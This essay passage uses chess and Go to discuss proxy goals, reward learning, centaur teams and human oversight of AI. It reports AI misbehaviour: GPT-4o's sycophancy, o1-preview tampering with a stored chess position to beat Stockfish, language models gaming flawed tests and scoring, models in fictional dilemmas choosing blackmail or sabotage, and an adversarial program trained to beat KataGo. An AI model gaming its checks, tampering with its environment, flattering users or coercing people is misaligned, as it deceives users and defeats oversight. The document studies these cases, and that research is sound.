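Many sacrifices pay off too late for any search to reach the end of the game. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. Training can correct the proxy in such cases. Suppose the network has learned to rate a type of position at −0.3 because White is behind in material, but White wins 60 of 100 training games from such positions, draws 20 and loses 20. The average result is (60 − 20)/100 = +0.4, so training raises the estimate towards that value. Fishtest gave Stockfish's developers a similar check on hand-written terms, since even a term that sounded sensible had to help the engine win games.

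Both corrections work because every game ends in a result that doesn't depend on the proxy. If nobody had defined checkmate, and programmers scored each game by the material left after 60 moves, self-play would run just as smoothly and the program would become very good at winning pieces. But it would also avoid sound sacrifices whose benefits came after move 60. Playing more games couldn't show that this was a mistake, because the material count would be correct by definition.

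OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward. A thumbs-up is a reasonable proxy for a helpful answer, but users give it soon after the answer, and training included no later test of whether the answer had helped, as checkmate tests a chess engine's moves. The correction came from people outside the training process, who looked at the model's behaviour and decided they didn't want it.

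### Changing the rules of chess

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, the study that supplied the piece values for different kinds of chess, also shows which questions self-play can answer. Tomašev and colleagues tried nine rule changes. One made stalemate a win for the player who forces it, as it was in shatranj, an ancestor of modern chess. Another, called Torpedo, let pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. For each version of chess, AlphaZero played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

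| | Ordinary chess | Stalemate wins | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's average score, 1 second per move | 51.8% | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| White's average score, 1 minute per move | 50.8% | 51.1% | 54.0% |
| Value of a rook in pawns | 5.63 | 4.76 | 3.58 |
| Plausible openings of 20 plies | 2.6 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

Unlike Torpedo, which changes how pawns move, the rule that makes stalemate a win changes only what counts as winning. Yet the rook lost almost a pawn in value, and the knight, bishop and queen also fell slightly, probably because the pawn itself is worth more. In ordinary chess, a king and pawn often can't beat a lone king because the defender escapes with stalemate. Under the new rule, many of these endings are wins. After people changed the goal, AlphaZero learned how to play for it without help.

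Kramnik, who worked on the study, had expected the stalemate rule to produce many more decisive games, but it produced only a few more. The published version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), reports 2.4 percent fewer draws than in ordinary chess at one second per move and 0.8 percent fewer at one minute. The researchers still listed the variant among the four that were more decisive than ordinary chess. From the same games, Kramnik judged the overall effect minor and doubted the rule would help top-level chess much.

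Kramnik liked Torpedo better. He found its attacking possibilities appealing and expected it to suit players who enjoy tactics. Players used the new pawn move in 94 percent of the games, and in 21 percent of the one-minute games a pawn promoted with it. But Torpedo gives White a larger advantage for moving first and has about half as many plausible openings. We can measure that trade-off from AlphaZero's games, but the measurements don't determine whether livelier play is worth a less even start. Even the count of openings is a proxy people chose because they believed a rich game should offer many reasonable ways to begin.

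AlphaZero's goal counted every win the same, however long it took. In one game under the stalemate rule, White was clearly winning by move 55 but didn't give checkmate until move 112. In another variant, where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen in a position it was already winning. A person who asks for a win usually wants it reasonably soon and without needlessly losing a queen. AlphaZero's builders put neither preference into the goal, though this did no harm in chess.

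People have since taken up some of the variants. Chess.com offers Torpedo, as well as versions without castling, with sideways pawn moves and with self-capture. Chennai hosted a tournament without castling in January 2020, and 89 percent of its games were decisive. The players were facing unfamiliar positions at fast speeds, so that percentage may fall as people learn the game.

### Language models that interfered with the game

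AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves, so it had no way to win except by playing chess. A language model that can run commands on a computer may have other ways to win. In early 2025, Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, which was far too strong for any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 percent of its trials and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. In one game, o1-preview altered the stored position to give itself a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

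The other five models never tried this unprompted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers gave them hints, and o1 and o3-mini, both newer than o1-preview, never did. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, called the rates approximate because companies change their models without telling anyone. o1-preview had interfered more often in preliminary tests, but the researchers left those trials out after the rate dropped. Heavy demand for R1 limited how long it could work on each move, so its measured success rate may be too low.

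Because the models couldn't complete the task honestly, the experiment is a poor guide to how often they would cheat in ordinary work. It is better evidence about what can be left out when a goal is specified. The rules of chess define a win and also restrict the moves that can lead to it. AlphaZero's training environment enforced both. Palisade's instruction mentioned only winning, and the computer didn't enforce the restrictions on moves. Before changing the position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". If that text reflects how the model reached its decision, it could already tell a fair win from an unfair one, and teaching it more about chess or about what people mean by winning would not have solved the problem.

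### Three sources of goals

Developers can give an AI system a goal through a result that a machine checks, through people's preferences or through written principles.

| Source of the goal | What decides the score | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable result | A proof checker or a set of tests | The theorem or the tests |
| Learned preferences | A model trained to predict people's choices | The choices, including on questions they find hard |
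| Written principles | A judgment of how well behaviour fits a text | The text and its application to new cases |

Formal proofs come closest to checkmate, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But people still choose what to prove. Wesselink and colleagues left open whether a published version of alpha-beta or their own criterion was at fault, and a proof checker can't settle that question because the answer depends on what people want from the search.

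Tests of computer programs leave more room for error. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gave language models programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer. A model had three attempts, saw the expected output after each one, and could decline to submit anything. Only an incorrect program could pass every test. This was one of the settings where models exploited the scoring most often, at least with easy problems.

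The researchers used eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a customer service model could withhold the link for rating it from angry customers. Every leading model they tested, most of them from 2025, exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it.

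Training on checkable results seems to make this worse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, one from before and one after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The later model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the earlier models were too weak to get far in the harder settings, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. Still, a model rewarded for passing tests may well have learned to pass flawed ones too.

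The usual way to learn preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores. Tesauro's backgammon network had learned in a similar way from an expert's choices between positions. Tesauro could also test the network by having it play games and seeing whether it won, but there is usually no such test for advice.

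Reward models commonly turn differences in score into predicted choices with the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, which makes it easy to see how a slight bias can grow. These numbers are invented:

1. When two answers are equally accurate, people choose the one that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time. On the Elo scale, agreement is worth 70 points.
2. On a hard question, people choose a correct answer over a wrong one only 55 percent of the time, so correctness is worth 35 points.
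3. If the two effects simply add up, a wrong answer that agrees with the user beats a correct answer that disagrees by 35 points.

People would pick the wrong answer in only 55 percent of such comparisons, but a language model trained to maximise the score would learn to give it every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then shapes the model's behaviour. It proposes a change to the training that prevents agreement from increasing and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what the usual training would produce. The change addresses a bias that people have already identified, so they would still need to find any others.

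*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't express everything a person cares about. More data of the same kind would leave the invented numbers unchanged, but better judges would change them. If judges recognised the correct answer 70 percent of the time, correctness would be worth 147 points and easily outweigh agreement. The argument is therefore strongest for questions where even careful judges can't tell which answer is right.

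### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models, a document that sets out how they should behave and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to train a model to follow it. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option in 22 percent of the tests, and the researchers compared several kinds of additional training. They measured its size in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

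| Additional training | Millions of tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% or less |

The small improvement in the second row is surprising, because every example showed the model refusing the kind of temptation it met in the tests. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice in the last row worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth as much text, although it put the user in the difficult situation instead of the AI. Claude produced this advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers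 left out the rewriting, the rate rose to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples with the model that Anthropic used to predict human preferences. This worked even less well than the ordinary examples of good behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in such unusual situations. The comparison favours written principles over learned preferences, but it tested only one preference model, well outside the conversations that model was mainly built for.

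The test score was also a proxy. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, yet misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The model trained on advice did best in the audit. An improvement on the tests was therefore stronger evidence of better behaviour overall when the training had not resembled the tests.

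In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of this training survived later reinforcement learning. Even so, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, which suggests that they hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents. The researchers don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. They also can't fully explain why the methods work. The examples that included reasons may have helped partly because they were better written in other ways.

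### Are values like piece values or like rules?

The rules of chess don't assign a value to the knight, but AlphaZero learned by playing that it is worth roughly three pawns. People who hope that an AI system could learn values from consequences can cite this as an example. Much of what people call their values may work the same way. Someone may prize punctuality or thrift because of what it leads to, and a system that observed enough lives could learn when these habits help.

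This view requires some way to score the consequences. A knight is worth three pawns only to a player who wants to win, and the same method would give it a very different value in a game where the aim is to lose every piece. A measured signal of the kind Silver and Sutton propose can replace checkmate only if it remains a good guide while a powerful system works to raise it, and the thumbs-up failed that test in GPT-4o. People probably judge better after they have lived with the results, but if their later judgment is the standard, somebody still has to decide how much later to ask them and what to do when they disagree.

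On the other view, human values resemble the rules of the game. Stalemate was a win in shatranj and is a draw today. AlphaZero learned to play well under both rules, and its games show how each affects play but not which is right. People would then have to tell an AI system what to value, as they told AlphaZero what counts as a win. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* proposes training models on prohibitions instead of preferences. Such prohibitions are somewhat like the rules of chess, which forbid certain moves without ranking the rest.

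Those who hold this second view must explain why people revise rules after seeing their effects. Players gave the queen and bishop longer moves and introduced castling, and Kramnik's opinion of the stalemate rule changed when he saw the games. The effects plainly influenced these judgments, although people still had to make them. A learner can also discover much about other people's goals by watching them. A program that studied human games could probably infer that both sides were trying to give checkmate, although it might also mistake their habits for goals, as NeuroChess did when it learned to bring its queen to the centre.

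The comparison between values and the rules of chess is weakest on completeness. The rules of chess determine the legal moves and the result in every position, so a short program can apply them without any information about their purpose. A constitution can't cover every situation in advance. Anyone who holds that values are like rules needs to explain why Claude learned so little from examples of correct behaviour until the examples included the reasons.

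## When a person improves an engine's play

People can also contribute during the game itself. In a centaur team, a person chooses moves with an engine's help and sometimes overrules it. For about a decade, such teams were arguably the strongest players in the world.

### Kasparov's experiment in León

Kasparov proposed this kind of chess after his matches with Deep Blue and called it Advanced Chess. He thought a computer would give players the confidence to try risky ideas. In a talk quoted in ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, he said he had considered a pawn advance in the previous day's game and could have checked it within five minutes with a machine.

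Kasparov tried the idea in 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer with an engine of his choice and a database of several million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Neither player had to fear a blunder any longer, and Topalov used the engine Fritz to defend.

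The match suggests that an engine gives more help to the player who is weaker at calculation. It doesn't show that either player improved the engine's play, because no engine played alone for comparison. If both men had just copied Fritz's moves, the match would probably have ended about level too. Six games is also a very small sample, and Kasparov recalled that the clock left little time to consult the computers.

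### Two amateurs and three computers

A 2005 tournament on the Playchess server came closer to testing whether people added anything. It was a freestyle event, open to any combination of people and machines, and some entries were engines playing alone. Two entries came from Hydra, a chess supercomputer with special hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both, running on 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

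ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that the winning team, ZackS, consisted of two amateurs from New Hampshire: Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½. If neither side used an engine, the Elo formula would give a player rated 1685 about half a point in 100 games against someone rated 2600.

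Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8:

1. They picked a few candidate moves, usually no more than three, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on.
2. Each of them explored different lines with the engines' help.
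3. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' opinions of it.

They also knew how each engine tended to judge particular kinds of position, and they tried to compensate for the horizon effect, in which an engine misses consequences beyond its search depth. They did much of their work before the games. In the third game of the final they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and their 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found months earlier. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, because they gained 15 seconds with every move.

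On move 23 of the same game, nearly all their engines ranked a quiet pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, hoping Black would misplace the queen before they advanced the centre pawns, and made the quiet pawn move a turn later. They won, but that doesn't show whether the queen move was better than the engines' choice.

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This is now the usual moral of the story, but the evidence for it is thin, even though it fits what the winners said about their work. The title depended on one decisive game, because the other three games of the final were draws. Cramton thought his team had probably been in a lost position at one point in an earlier match. The teams also differed in their hardware, engines and opening preparation, and nobody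 played the same games with the same computers and a different process.

### How much stronger were the centaurs?

Results in later freestyle events were more mixed. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer playing alone finished first of 112 entrants in a qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich won, working with Iweta Rajlich, an International Master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, the leading engine of the time, so the team knew its engine's habits unusually well.

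Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. They had Rybka 3 evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position. A statistical model then estimated what rating a player would need in order to choose moves as good as the ones actually played. They applied it to three freestyle finals from 2007–08, to games from the same period between engines playing alone, and to an engine championship from 2013:

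| Games | Estimated rating | Range of uncertainty | Estimate without moves after move 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

On the full games, the centaurs were 121 rating points ahead of the engines of their day, which gives an expected score of about 67 percent. More than half of that lead came from very long games. The engines often played well past move 60, where their estimated quality was lower, while freestyle games seldom lasted that long. Without those late moves, the lead shrinks to 56 points, which is still more than chance would usually produce. By 2013, engines alone had almost caught up with the centaurs of five years earlier, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the old advantage no longer existed.

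These ratings are less reliable than they look. Regan warned in a later paper, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100, which is where the centaurs' ratings fall. The method was also trained on games by players rated 1600 to 2700, so any figure near 3000 is an extrapolation. And many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could lead Rybka 3 to evaluate their moves as better than they were.

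To avoid that bias, Regan repeated the comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* with Stockfish 4, an engine that didn't exist under that name when the games took place. He ranked about 850 freestyle performances together with about 850 engine performances from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by average error size.

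The difference between these two rankings probably comes from the positions the teams reached. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle teams, like people playing without computers, steered games into positions with few reasonable moves. When only one recapture avoids losing a piece, any strong player will choose the same move as Stockfish, so such positions raise the matching score without requiring better play. Engines playing alone kept more options open for longer. The people in freestyle teams therefore clearly influenced the games, even where it is doubtful that they improved the play.

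Engines helped most reliably by preventing blunders. Regan and colleagues found that in ordinary human games, players scored 2 to 3 percent less from equally good positions when it was their turn to move. The player to move has the first chance to blunder. Games between computers showed no such effect.

### Correspondence chess and the meaning of a draw

Centaur play survives at the highest level in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, so a championship game is usually one person with engines against another. Almost all of these games are now draws. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, one player gave unofficial counts of 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd world championship final, which began in 2022, and 13 draws and no decisive games so far in the 34th, which began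 in 2024. The same player counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates tournament, one stage below the final. The loser of that game lost it by playing a move that wasn't among the engine's first five choices.

The draws alone can't establish the user's conclusion that people no longer matter in engine play at this level, because every game had a person on each side. If each person improved their engine's play by the same amount, the games would still be even.

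Draws also hide small improvements, as they do in matches between engines. If the starting position is a draw with correct play, as nearly everyone believes, a person might halve the number of small inaccuracies in an engine's play without changing any result.

Even a real difference in results could go undetected for some time. If one game in 100 had a winner on average, 126 straight draws would still happen about 28 percent of the time. The draws do rule out any team having a large advantage over the others. A team that won one game in 100 and drew the rest would be only about 3.5 Elo points stronger than its opponents.

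A proper test would put a centaur against the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and thinking time. The organisers would choose unbalanced openings and have both players take each side, as in engine championships. A user in the Lichess discussion suggested a simpler test: entering ICCF events and playing whatever move Stockfish 17.1 chose after three minutes. The user expected every game to be a draw but didn't know anyone willing to make the effort.

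Some correspondence players still believe they contribute. One forum member argued that people are essential in the opening, where the board is full of pieces and the consequences of a move lie far beyond the engine's search. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, told the magazine *New In Chess* that the key is long-term planning. In one game, he spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a pawn by one square, while avoiding a draw under the fifty-move rule. He was convinced that no computer would have found the plan, and it is believable that search would miss one so slow. But the game ended in a draw after 119 moves, and Edwards's wins in that final reportedly came from one opponent who entered the wrong move and another who withdrew.

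The same forum discussion includes an example of a person making the play worse. In an ICCF qualifier, where players had an average of five days per move, one player recaptured with a knight instead of a queen and lost. Even the weak version of Stockfish that runs in a web browser shows almost immediately that the knight capture loses the equivalent of about six pawns.

### When overruling the engine pays

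A person who always agrees with the engine can't improve its choice of moves. Suppose that whenever the two disagree, one of them has the right move. If the person overrules the engine every time, the share of right moves changes by

gain = P(disagree) × [P(person right) − P(engine right)]

where both probabilities in the brackets refer only to the disagreements. For example, a strong player might disagree with the engine on 5 percent of moves and be right in 10 percent of those cases. The gain is then 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.90) = −0.04, so the person makes 4 moves in every 100 worse.

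This player is still right sometimes, and could help by overruling the engine only in those cases. The difficulty is recognising them. Suppose the player picks out one disagreement in 50 and is right in 60 percent of these. Over 100,000 moves, the two policies compare like this:

| Policy | Times overruled | Person right | Engine right | Net change in right moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule in every disagreement | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | −4,000 |
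| Overrule in one disagreement in 50 | 100 | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The selective player improves 2 moves in 10,000, or one move in every 125 games at 40 moves a game. The player also misses 440 of the 500 cases where their own move was right, because they can't tell these apart from the thousands where it was wrong. If slight overconfidence meant the player was right in only 45 percent of the chosen cases, overruling the engine would do more harm than good.

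The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but in chess some lose more than others. Someone who is right in only 40 percent of the chosen cases can still help if being right usually saves half a point and being wrong usually loses a tenth. The average gain is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 points each time. By this reasoning, Edwards's plan would be worth trying, because even a small chance of success is a gain when the engine finds only a draw and the plan can't lose.

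Cramton and Stephen had a better opportunity, because they could choose between engines. Suppose two equally strong engines disagree on 20 percent of moves, and each is right in half of those cases. Someone who picks the right engine in 55 percent of them gains 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.01, or one more correct move in every 100. This is 50 times the gain of the selective player in the table, and it requires only a slight ability to tell which engine to trust. Engines in 2005 had familiar weaknesses, and a patient amateur could learn which kinds of position each one misjudged without understanding chess better than the engines did.

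*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, supports the idea that this is a separate skill. They compared results from ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments, and found that the ability to play well with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess ability. Strong players may trust their own judgment too often, as the formula would predict, though people who enter centaur tournaments are not a random sample of chess players. The finding is better evidence for Kasparov's point about process than ZackS's victory is, because it doesn't depend on one team.

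Engines have since become much stronger than the ones in these events. A person can still compare Stockfish with Leela, which is nearly as strong and was trained differently. But it is much harder to tell which engine is right when both are stronger than the person, and a program could also make the comparison.

### Measuring today's gap

One way to measure how far engines are ahead of people is to find the head start that makes their games even. Leela's developers have trained networks specially for starting without a knight, and Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games under this handicap. The extra knight is worth about three pawns, so a grandmaster who loses that advantage over 40 moves loses an average of 0.075 pawns per move compared with Leela, though much of the loss usually comes from a few larger mistakes. The player would not notice most of the smaller losses at the time, which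 is why it is so hard to know when to overrule an engine. Fast games exaggerate the engine's lead, since people gain a lot from extra thinking time.

The best recent measurement with long thinking times comes from Go. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, which is similar to starting a chess game with extra pieces. He lost the first game and won the second by 4½ points after 290 moves and nearly five hours. According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with a handicap.

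Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11½ points, taking the match 2–1. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting and secure territory. He began his main attack at move 80, turned the area he surrounded into a safe lead, and kept checking the count until the end. Most people in the Go world had thought one win would be a success, because KataGo had crushed other professionals with the same handicap.

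At the start of the third game, Shin had an estimated lead of 18½ points and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. He had lost the first game from the same handicap. Such an estimate assumes strong play from both sides, so it can be far too optimistic about a person. Shin finished 14 points short of that initial lead in the second game and 7 points short in the third. These figures probably overstate how much worse his moves were, since a player who is ahead can sensibly give up points for safety.

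AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. Shin's victory shows that a person can still win from an advantage against a program this strong, but it gives no reason to expect that Shin would improve KataGo's play by overruling it. If the best player in the world needs two extra stones to win, KataGo will be right in the great majority of their disagreements.

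### A partner that expects mistakes

An engine can also improve the team by adapting to the person. Minimax assumes that everyone will play the best move, including the engine's own side, and this assumption is false if a person makes the next move. Suppose an engine and a person take turns for the same team, and the engine has two moves to choose from. With invented results on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, the moves compare like this:

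| Engine's move | Result if the partner finds the best follow-up | Result if not | Chance that the partner finds it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.6 | 25% | −0.30 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 75% | +0.25 |

An ordinary engine plays A because +0.6 is better than +0.3, but B is much better for the team. To choose B, the engine needs the fourth column, which self-play can't provide. AlphaZero's games contain only AlphaZero's mistakes, so the chance that a club player will find a particular move has to be estimated from club players' games.

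A weakened engine can lose as often as a human player while making quite different mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths, some of them about as strong as amateur players. These versions chose the move a person had played only 33 to 41 percent of the time. The paper introduced Maia, a set of neural networks with the same basic design as Leela's but trained on people's games from Lichess. Each network learned from players of a particular rating and predicted their next move without any search. The best ones were right about half the time.

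Newer models predict people better. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (2026), a programmer who blogs as Marcus (not Gary Marcus, the critic of AlphaZero) compared three of them on 28,000 positions from fast games played in September 2026, after the training data for all three had ended:

| Model | Weights | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% |
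| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% |
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% |
| Maia-2 | not given | 50% |
| Stockfish limited to the player's rating | not given | 24–40% |

The top three models are effectively tied. The programmer built Chessbook-1, so a tie is more believable than a win would have been. All three predicted strong players' moves more accurately, getting about 63 percent right for players rated above 2600 on Lichess and about 48 percent for those rated below 1000. No model could reach 100 percent, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

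A model can predict human moves well and still not play like a person. If it gives strange blunders a 5 percent probability on each move and picks its moves according to its probabilities, it will make about two such blunders in a 40-move game, and a good opponent will beat it. Chessbook-1 and Allie receive the time left on both clocks, which matters because people play differently when they have only seconds left. Maia-3 doesn't receive the clock times, and its training left out the part of each game after a player dropped below 30 seconds.

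In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues used Maia to build engines that work well with weaker partners. In one version of their game, each side had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss decided which made the next move. In another, called hand and brain, one partner named the type of piece to move and the other chose the move. The researchers designed several strong engines for these games, including one that used Maia's predictions in its search. Teams with the new engines beat teams with Leela, although Leela was the better player on its own.

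The experiment shows that the strongest engine isn't always the best teammate. But the weak partner was Maia rather than a person, so the engines could predict its mistakes with unusual accuracy. A person would be less predictable, and might also change their play after getting used to the engine.

### Teams outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and teams of the two on many other tasks. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but not negligible. Topalov's result in León was an example of the comparison with people alone. Regan's ratings address the comparison with the better of the two, which is the one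 that matters when deciding whether to keep a person involved for accuracy.

Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, and adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better. This roughly matches the override formula, because the better partner is right in most disagreements and a person who is good at the task is more likely to recognise when the AI is wrong. Teams did worse than the better partner alone mainly in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image, and did better when creating something, such as a text. A person can add to a draft and keep the rest, but overruling a decision replaces it completely. Few of the experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023, involved creating anything, so the result for those tasks is less certain.

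A later experiment with doctors fits the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those who used only their usual sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers but made little use of them. However, the researchers had written up the cases in advance, so GPT-4 did not have to question or examine a patient.

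Hurricane forecasting offers a practical comparison with checkable results. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center see the output of many models, including one from Google DeepMind, before issuing an official forecast. According to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts did during the 2026 season up to 6 September. Its advantage reached 30 percent for forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equal at predicting storm strength.

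The forecasters could have matched the model on storm paths by copying it. They had reason not to, because nobody could be sure before the season which model would do best, and relying on several protects against one that suddenly fails. The comparison also covers few storms, since it spans only part of one season. But if the same model keeps doing best, forecasters will need a good reason to depart from its predicted path, just as a correspondence player needs one to depart from Stockfish's move.

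People are still better than AI models at some kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

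Epoch's staff are in roughly the position of a grandmaster using an engine from the early 1990s. They will be right in many of their disagreements with the model, and they can often tell when they are. Research has no equivalent of checkmate to settle these disagreements, so the grades depend on the staff's own idea of good research. The models would have judged poorly when to defer to a person, because they chose their own output even when the human work was better.

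## What human oversight is for once the machine plays better

Epoch's staff can correct a model's research because they still know more about good research than the model does. A chess player checking Stockfish is in the opposite position, and would usually make its moves worse by changing them. If the only purpose of oversight were to improve moves, people could stop overseeing a machine once it played better than they did. But oversight covers at least four different jobs, and chess has much more to teach about some of them than others:

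| Job | Question for the overseer | Evidence from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Improving single decisions | Is this move right? | Strong, because many thousands of games have measured it |
| Finding systematic errors | Does the system misjudge a whole class of positions? | Moderate, with better evidence from Go |
| Checking the goal | Is the system trying to do what people want? | Weak, because the rules fix the goal and ordinary engines have no other |
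| Holding authority and responsibility | Who may stop the system, and who answers for the result? | Very weak, because a lost game harms nobody |

### How a weak program beat KataGo

The clearest case of a systematic error in a superhuman program comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, the program that Shin Jin-seo later played with a handicap. They used AlphaZero's method with two main changes:

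1. The adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so it started against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

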